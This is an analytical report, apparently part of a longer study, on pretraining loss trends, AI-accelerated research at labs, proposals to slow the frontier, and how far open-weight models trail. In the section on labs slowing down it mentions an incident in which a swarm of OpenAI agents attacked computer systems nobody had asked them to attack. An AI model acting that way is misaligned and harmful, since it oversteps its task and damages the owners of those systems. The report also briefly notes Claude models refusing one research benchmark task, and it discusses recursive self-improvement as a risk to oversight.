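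## The pace of pretraining

Reinforcement learning works better on a strong pretrained model, so slow progress in pretraining would eventually hold back everything the labs build on their pretrained models and give followers time to catch up. In 2024 and 2025, many observers believed that pretraining had slowed. OpenAI retired its very large GPT-4.5 model soon after releasing it, and most of the visible progress came from reasoning models. Outsiders couldn't check this because the labs rarely shared their pretraining losses.

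On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, beginning with GPT-3.5. The aim was to persuade labs to adopt common limits on loss and to stop at each limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would see from the figures where OpenAI stands.

### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a fixed set of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, so e^(−loss) is the geometric mean of p.

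| Model | Date | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.90 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The figure for the unreleased model appears in 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. So between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads the same graph as confirming that pretraining never plateaued. That fits 2026, but the people who thought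 pretraining had stalled were largely right about OpenAI at the time.

Small reductions in loss have coincided with large gains in ability. OpenAI's models showed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once their loss fell below 0.8, according to 虎嗅's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and they began solving one after another at a loss of about 0.76. Reducing the loss from 0.80 to 0.76 raises the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token from 45% to only 47%. Reinforcement learning also contributed to the gains in ability.

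### What the figures leave out

Loss does not capture the effects of post-training, so GPT-4o and o3 look identical on this measure. The graph also plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see it plotted against computation, because that would show how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

Changes in how a model divides text into tokens can distort the comparison too. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o, which has about twice as many possible tokens as the one in GPT-4. A larger vocabulary usually cuts the same text into fewer pieces, and each piece is then harder to predict:

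loss per token = total loss on the text / number of tokens

If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's score of 0.91 would become 0.96 on the new basis. GPT-4o's 0.90 would then be a real improvement that the published figures don't show. The correction would add roughly 0.015 a year to OpenAI's progress before 2026, making the slow period less slow, but it would not explain the drop that followed.

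### A sevenfold acceleration

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR puts the ratio at about four to ten, depending on the method of fitting, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The tokenizer correction above would bring the ratio close to the bottom of that range.

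The scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues used, L = E + A × C^(−α), predicts the opposite pattern. If computation C grows by a factor g each year, then at any moment

yearly fall in loss = α × ln(g) × (L − E)

Suppose a lab's effective computation grows 14-fold a year, 5-fold from larger runs and 2.8-fold from better algorithms. With an α of 0.155 and a loss that starts 0.4 above the floor, the loss falls by 0.13 in the first year, 0.09 in the second and 0.06 in the third.

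The formula also shows which of OpenAI's two periods is unusual. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for its code, but we can try several values and calculate how fast effective computation must have grown to produce each slope. The table uses a typical loss of 0.9 for the slow period and 0.8 for the fast one.

| Assumed floor E | Implied yearly growth before February 2026 | Implied yearly growth since |
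|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 7.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 29-fold |

Some of the growth rates for 2026 are above the 14-fold expected of a frontier lab and some are below it, but the earlier rates are far too low. A company whose training runs grew 5-fold a year should have done much better than 1.4-fold even if its researchers had discovered nothing. On these numbers, OpenAI's recent progress is roughly normal, and its progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually poor.

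This depends on α, which Gundlach and colleagues took from general text rather than from OpenAI's code. With the older estimate of 0.057, the slow period still implies only 1.5-fold growth at a floor of zero, but the fast period implies 31-fold growth, which would be hard to explain as a return to normal.

### Larger runs and a late catch-up

More computation must explain some of the fall, but GPT-4.5 is evidence that it can't explain all of it. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much computation as GPT-4o, but its loss was only about 0.027 lower. If every further tenfold increase had lowered the loss by the same amount, the unreleased model would have needed roughly 200,000 times as much computation as GPT-4.5. OpenAI must have found better methods or data, or fixed something that had gone wrong with GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient for its size, which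 suggests the last of these.

gw offers a specific history. OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem with a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put the length of a very large training run at three or four months, so OpenAI had time to follow Spud with one or more larger runs on chips it had already accumulated. gw does not claim to have proved this but considers it the default explanation that others have to beat.

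The account fits the timing, since Spud appeared almost exactly where METR's line bends. It also fits the table above. If OpenAI's researchers kept making discoveries between 2023 and 2025 but couldn't put them into a working large model, the discoveries would all show up at once. From GPT-4 to the unreleased model, the loss fell by 0.178 in about 3.7 years, or 0.048 a year, which is about twice the pace of METR's slow period rather than seven times.

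### Help from AI

OpenAI now uses Codex, its coding agent, in pretraining research. 虎嗅 reports that one researcher traced a key insight behind GPT-6.2 Astra to a discussion with Codex, and that another had an idea for an algorithm that worked only after Codex suggested a change. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that OpenAI's agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

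These dates make AI help a poor explanation for the start of the acceleration. A model released in February or March 2026 relied mostly on research from 2025, when the agents were even weaker. AI help could explain more of the later improvement, up to GPT-6.2 and the unreleased model. We can't tell how much more from anecdotes about two insights, because the researchers might have found the same ideas on their own a few weeks later.

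### Whether the improvement is real

The fall could also come from the test. If later training data contained copies of the test code, for example through newer versions of the same files, the models could have memorized parts of it. A memorized token has a loss near zero, so if a model has memorized a share f of the test,

measured loss = (1 − f) × true loss

To get from GPT-4.5's 0.876 down to 0.732 through leakage alone, a model would need to have memorized about 16% of the test set's tokens, or more if the memorized passages were already easy to predict. That is a lot of leakage for a test set that OpenAI deliberately kept separate. Leakage of 2% or 3% would be easier to miss but would explain only a small part of the drop.

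The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. The small test set is less of a problem here because every model was tested on the same code, so an unlucky selection would mostly shift all the scores together.

Ord's more serious objection is that the test consists of code, and developers have put more emphasis on code in recent training. A model that has read more code gets better at predicting code, whether or not it improves at anything else. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against this objection. It measures the base losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three losses were correlated across models, and each predicted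 capability about equally well.

But those models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and large models predict nearly every kind of text better than small ones, which alone would produce a strong correlation. Ord's objection concerns successive models from one company that may have changed its mix of data, and Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models. A loss curve for those models on ordinary prose would settle much of the question.

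### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, 2026. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different test data, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

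Anthropic's milder bend supports gw's explanation, since a lab that never stalled had less to catch up on and its curve should bend less. But catching up alone would not explain why Anthropic's curve bent at all. Something both labs shared, such as larger data centers, better data or help from AI, probably sped them up too. Larger training runs seem unlikely to be the main cause at Anthropic, since most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

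Anthropic's figures also make it harder to dismiss the acceleration as a flaw in OpenAI's test. Leaked files in OpenAI's code would not affect Anthropic's curve, though a general shift toward training on code could affect both companies' curves if Anthropic's test data contain much code.

### Why capability scores show no break

Models' test results have not obviously started improving faster, though one would expect them to if pretraining had suddenly become much better. Techkoll reports that METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich observe in a research note of December 5, 2026, that neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster.

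Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In 2026, the loss fell quickly, but the best score stayed on its existing trend.

METR's proposed explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Both indexes let models reason at length before answering, so a developer can raise its scores in two ways. It can improve the base model, which lowers the loss, or teach the model to make better use of a long output, which hardly changes the loss. OpenAI's balance between the two has shifted over time. METR presents this as a hypothesis in an unfinished note that has had less review than its full reports.

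The two effects add up to a steady trend only if gains from longer reasoning slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. That timing would be a coincidence if the two changes were unrelated, but it is plausible because labs move chips and staff between the two kinds of work, and RL budgets could not keep growing tenfold per model for long.

GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.027 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored about 10 points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI. At that ratio, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would bring 58 points a year, about four times what the frontier has gained. This is weak evidence, because it rests on one pair of models and GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training. Still, the mismatch between loss and score gives some support to Ord, since extra training on code would lower the loss on code by more than it raised general ability.

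The indexes may also be too imprecise to show a modest acceleration. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If the pace had doubled in February from 14 to 28 points a year, the frontier would have been about 10 points above trend by November, and Epoch AI would probably have noticed. A 25% speed-up would have added under 3 points, which is within the error of a single score. METR separately estimates that Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, but that change came before the break in OpenAI's loss trend.

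Among the open-weight models Ivanov studied, ECI scores at the same base loss rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). This is about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall, so lower loss may account for the other half. Ivanov acknowledges that it is unknown whether the same split holds for the closed labs.

### Better data and better models

The loss curves don't show what the labs changed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) instead used published model recipes and public collections of training text, choosing one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers such things as architecture, optimizer and initial settings. They then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text or a 2025 recipe with 2019 text.

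The study compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because a model tends to do best on text like its own training data. It measured how much less computation a newer recipe or dataset needed to reach the same score. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so better data helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

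Together the savings come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year:

12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44

44^(1/6) ≈ 1.9

The data improved partly because there was more of it. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Later collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained other models to select the passages that improve performance most.

Patel and Han trained their models at a tiny scale. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP costs about $23 at the data center prices used earlier, and Covenant-72B took 48,000 times as much computation. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, so careful selection helps them more than it helps large ones. A large model also needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same passages dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, less selective collection.

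Another reason the experiment probably undervalues better recipes is that its runs were small. Patel and Han argue that much model research was mainly meant to make large runs possible at all, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A $23 run doesn't have these problems, so the fixes appear worthless. They also did not test synthetic data, which labs use widely and which may matter more as labs run out of new text from the web.

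### What a decentralized network can copy

All the data and recipes in the experiment were public, so a decentralized network could adopt them immediately. Better data is the easiest improvement to adopt because it does not increase the traffic between machines, and Covenant-72B did adopt it. A network that started in 2026 with the public methods of 2025 would get most of the 44-fold saving without paying for the research.

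Some public improvements help a decentralized network less than a frontier lab because their benefit grows with the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture of experts, the type of design that DeepSeek-V3 uses, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If that factor rose by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute, it would be about 2.8 for a run of Covenant-72B's size. The 10²⁵ FLOP run would then gain about 1.4 times as much from the same method.

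Slow connections make this design even less attractive. With DiLoCo, a node sends an update for every parameter, including the many that a mixture of experts leaves unused for any given token. A network training DeepSeek-V3 would therefore exchange about 18 times as much data for each operation as it would with an ordinary 37-billion-parameter model. Compression can offset much of that increase, but the network also needs those savings for other purposes.

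The improvements behind the 2026 acceleration are mostly private. OpenAI published its losses but not the methods, data or computation that produced them. Even simple choices, such as how much code to include in the training mix, can be valuable secrets. Raschka expects further gains from this kind of routine work, and a lab can test many mixtures for each one that a small project can test. Outsiders would also find it hard to reconstruct synthetic data and the methods that keep training stable across hundreds of thousands of chips, though a network of 20 nodes has little need for those stability methods.

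### The effect on the gap

Faster pretraining widens the gap only to the extent that the gains are private or depend on size, because public gains help both sides. A network whose runs grew 5-fold a year, and which gained another 1.9-fold a year from public data and recipes, would increase its effective computation about 9.4-fold a year. By the scaling formula with α at 0.155, OpenAI's recent progress is faster than that only if the floor for its code is above about 0.35. With α at 0.057, its progress is faster whatever the floor.

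Even the 9.4-fold network is hypothetical, because no decentralized run has exceeded Covenant-72B since March 2026. Over the next eight months, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.1 on METR's trend. The loss gap almost certainly grew in 2026, though it may still shrink eventually, as Gundlach and colleagues predict. Better base models also make the labs' reinforcement learning more productive, and decentralized networks can only partly make up for this by downloading open-weight models.

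How long OpenAI's loss keeps falling this fast depends on the cause. If gw is right, OpenAI will run out of delayed improvements and its loss will fall more slowly. The gap will then be wider than before but will no longer grow for this reason. If AI-assisted research is now the main cause, the loss should keep falling as fast or faster, and networks without equally good research agents will fall further behind each year. Starting from November 2026, OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 by about February 2027 at its recent pace, or by about May 2028 at its old pace.

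## AI systems that speed up the labs' own research

A lab with the best AI model can use it, before anyone else can, to build the next one. If the model speeds up research enough, the lab's lead reinforces itself, because each model helps the lab build a better one faster. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors.

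*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers take the labs' use of AI as a sign that fully automated research is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Even a large speed-up would widen the labs' lead only if followers could not get the same help from AI.

### Two developers and their tools

A small model shows when the gap grows. Let L be the capability of the lab's best model and F that of the follower's, both in index points above the level at which AI starts to help with research. Each developer's progress, in points per year, depends on T, the capability of the best model it can use:

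speed = a + b × T

The lab uses its own newest model, so its T is L. If the follower can use only its own models, its T is F, and the gap G = L − F changes at the rate

dG/dt = b × G

The gap then grows exponentially. If the follower can use the lab's newest model at the same time as the lab, T is L for both and the gap stays constant. If the lab releases each model h years after it starts using it, the gap changes at the rate

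dG/dt = b × (L(t) − L(t − h))

The expression in brackets is the lab's progress during the delay, so the gap grows in proportion to the lab's progress that the public doesn't have.

For illustration, let a be 14 and b be 0.7, so that a tool at 20 points doubles the speed of research. The lab starts at 20 points and the follower at 10, which puts the follower 4.9 months behind. In the last two rows of the table, the follower has half the lab's research capacity, so it works at half the lab's speed when both use the same tool.

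| Best model the follower can use | Research capacity | Gap after a year | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | Equal | 20 points | 4.9 months |
| The lab's, three months late | Equal | 16.5 points | 3.9 months |
| The lab's, at once | Equal | 10 points | 2.3 months |
| The lab's, at once | Half | 30 points | 8.1 months |
| Its own | Half | 38 points | 10.9 months |

With equal capacity and only its own models, the follower repeats the lab's path 4.9 months later, so the gap in points doubles while the lag in months stays the same. The lag grows only if the follower is also short of something else, such as chips. In that case, even immediate access to the lab's best model doesn't keep the gap steady. Decentralized networks have such a shortage, with far less than half of a lab's capacity.

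### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Early evidence of a speed-up came from counting code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. For example, if coding and other work carry equal weight and multiply together, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

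METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the models instead. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

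METR's main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

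METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Its tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. If so, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would have been 1.18 times as fast as before:

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

AI help would then be speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.6. With the estimate of 1.4 and the same 80% share, the factor is only 1.3. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

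Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld confidential details that could speed up its competitors, which implies that the missing material could help followers catch up. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped, midway through, a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

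The speed-up is harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI was more doubtful in September, before METR published. He told Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, that the data the labs had released were not strong evidence of imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. He was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on the Codex agent was doubling every month.

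Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

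### How efficiently models choose experiments

METR's estimate covers everything that Anthropic's staff and models do together. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates the skill of deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. Its eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, are kept secret. The model being tested only describes experiments. A separate agent, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single H100 chip, for at most 40 hours of computing.

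Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to work under the same conditions. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each task:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before that.

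At that rate, a follower whose tools are four months old would need 2^(4/3), or about 2.5 times, as much computing to get the same result from its experiments, compared with 1.2 times at the earlier rate. Both figures assume that the trend on these tasks carries over to real research, which is uncertain because frontier experiments run on far more than one chip and rarely come with a quick, clean score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half.

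Measured by final scores instead of speed, the models' performance doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models mainly reach a good result sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments, and found none with a component missing from the existing literature. But the human experts produced none either, so the tasks may not have required new ideas.

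### Whether followers benefit as much

Anyone with a few hundred dollars can rent a released model like Opus 5.5. If a lab and a decentralized network both use one to make their experiments 2.3 times as efficient, the ratio between their efficiencies stays the same. A network can also run open-weight models, which Mozilla estimates are about four months behind closed ones. Access to released models therefore removes much of the advantage that labs would otherwise gain from using AI in their research.

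They do not remove the need for chips, because someone still has to run the experiments. Whether this matters depends on how well AI labor can replace computing power, the quantity σ that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Suppose a lab has equal amounts of labor and chips, and a network has a tenth of the lab's labor and a hundredth of its chips. AI then doubles the labor on both sides. Putting these numbers into the standard formula for research effort gives:

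| How easily labor replaces chips | Lab's gain in research effort | Network's gain |
|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 33% | 5% |
| Easily (σ = 2.58) | 47% | 78% |

The same tool could help either the lab or the network more, depending on the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu's data don't settle which, because their first estimate is the higher value and their second is below 0.5. Choosing better experiments works like having more chips rather than more labor, so it helps a team with few chips whatever the value of σ.

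Diminishing returns could also stop the lead from feeding itself. The two-developer model assumed that each point takes the same amount of research, but the easiest improvements may come first. Suppose the research needed for another point rises as fast as AI help does:

speed = 14 × (1 + T/20) / (1 + own capability/20)

A follower that uses only its own models now improves by 14 points a year, the same as the lab, so the gap stays constant. A follower with access to the lab's model starts at 18.7 points a year and begins to catch up, because it has a better tool and easier problems to solve.

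So far, METR has seen no such slowdown at Anthropic. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Outsiders can check this part of the assessment least, because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks.

### Models that the labs hold back

Followers can rent only what the labs release. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In the two-developer example, a release delay of about five months makes access to the lab's model worthless to the follower, because by then the follower's own model is just as good. If the lab keeps making progress while releases are paused, followers move toward the first row of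 the table.

Released models can also refuse the work. Jaffe and Sherburn report that Opus 5.5 and another Claude model, Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks. Unlike a paying customer, a lab can change such behavior in its own model for its staff.

Labs can also run far more copies of a model than outsiders and let each one think for longer. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that labs have 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. It is unclear how much the extra computing helps. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect.

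Restricted release matters less to decentralized networks than the shortage of chips does. A network three or four years behind can still make great progress with last year's tools. Restricted release does more harm to a well-funded company just behind the leaders, since the newest model may be the main thing it lacks.

### If the labs slow down

The lead could also shrink because the labs choose, or have, to slow down. By December 2026 the best decentralized model was at least 43 points behind the frontier. Between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, decentralized models had improved by at most about 20 points a year. If they returned to that pace, the time needed to close the gap would depend heavily on the labs:

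| Frontier's pace | Time for a network to catch up |
|---|---|
| 7 points a year | at least 3.3 years |
| 14 points a year | at least 7 years |
| 28 points a year | never |

Amodei's September essay proposed slowing down in three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He cited recursive self-improvement and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. In November, Pachocki proposed common limits on loss.

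*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable and sets out principles for legislation. These include mandatory testing, a waiting period before a lab can use a much stronger model to improve later ones, and a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants governments to be able to block a lab's internal training and use of a model, as well as its release.

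Acting alone, Anthropic has let in outside evaluators and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The Straits Times notes that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. In the two-developer example, a 14-day wait initially slows the lab by about 3%, a 60-day wait by 11% and a 90-day wait by 16%. Even with a 90-day wait, the lab would work much faster than it would without AI help.

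Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. At the faster pace METR measured, six weeks of progress is about 3 points. A rival lab could use that time to catch up, but the delay makes little difference to a network 43 points behind.

The same proposals would make it harder for some followers to catch up. Stanton quotes Amodei's call for strong export controls on chips, limits on China's remote access to data centers, tighter protection of model weights and algorithms, and a crackdown on distillation (training on a rival's outputs). These measures target China, but Chinese companies publish many of the open-weight models that networks build on. If the controls worked, a network could lose access to better starting models even as the frontier slowed.

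As of early December 2026, the United States had no binding limit on the pace of AI development. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, advocated steps similar to Amodei's plan for outside evaluators. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January and had promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto it. Amodei warned that if even one company defected, the public would be at risk. That company would also keep advancing the frontier, so the decentralized networks would gain nothing from the other labs' restraint.

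## Open weights, copying and distillation as ways to catch up

The 43-point gap separates the frontier from the best model that a network has pretrained. A network can start much closer to the frontier by downloading an open-weight model and training it further, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-2. Epoch AI scores Llama 2 70B, which Covenant-72B roughly matched, at 113.1 on its Epoch Capabilities Index. It scores Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, at 151.6. Each tenfold increase in training computation adds about 9 points, so a network with unchanged methods would need almost 20,000 times Covenant-72B's computation to make up the 38.5-point difference by pretraining its own model.

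How close it can start depends on how far the best open-weight models trail, and estimates range from about two months to ten.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the world's best model by an average of three months, or about 7 index points, between January 2023 and October 2025. For January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found a lag of four months and 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11). For each day in that period, the 2026 study takes the best open-weight model available and looks for the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better.

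The word "significantly" sets a low bar for open models. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and an open model counts as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months. The 8-point gap fits the longer figure better, since a frontier that gains 14 points a year takes about seven months to gain 8.

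The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is growing. The three-month figure is an average over nearly three years and the four-month figure covers only five months, so one or two late releases could account for the difference.

Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. In results from the first half of 2026, open models trailed closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. The lag is the number of months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass a given score, measured at scores usually 5 percentage points apart. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 passed several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier,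 and it has grown since.

The most likely explanation is that some developers train on tasks that resemble the public tests, or fail to remove test questions from their training data. But part of the gap on private tests may reflect bad hosting rather than weaker models. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

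*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds, by contrast, that open models are catching up faster. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1, which began the reasoning era, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of agents. The paper concludes that the time roughly halves with each era.

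The halving depends on which model starts the latest era. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it, only 29% less than 8.5 months. The method also measures how quickly a breakthrough spreads rather than how far ahead the leaders are by then. When an updated R1 caught up with o1 in May 2025, OpenAI had already released o3. Cloutier and colleagues also caution that their staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 outscored it on their tests.

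The lag also depends on which open model is tested. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Two months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) found similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model six months older.

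### Cybersecurity

Governments have measured the lag most carefully in cybersecurity, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag at four to seven months. The range comes from two kinds of test.

In the first test, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.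 AISI treats the simulated network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made one of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. A model that falls short of them in July is only three months behind, however big the jump was. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, Kimi K3 reached an average of step 17 on the simulated network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI also gave models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their choice through 20 of them on average, while Kimi K3 did so through none.

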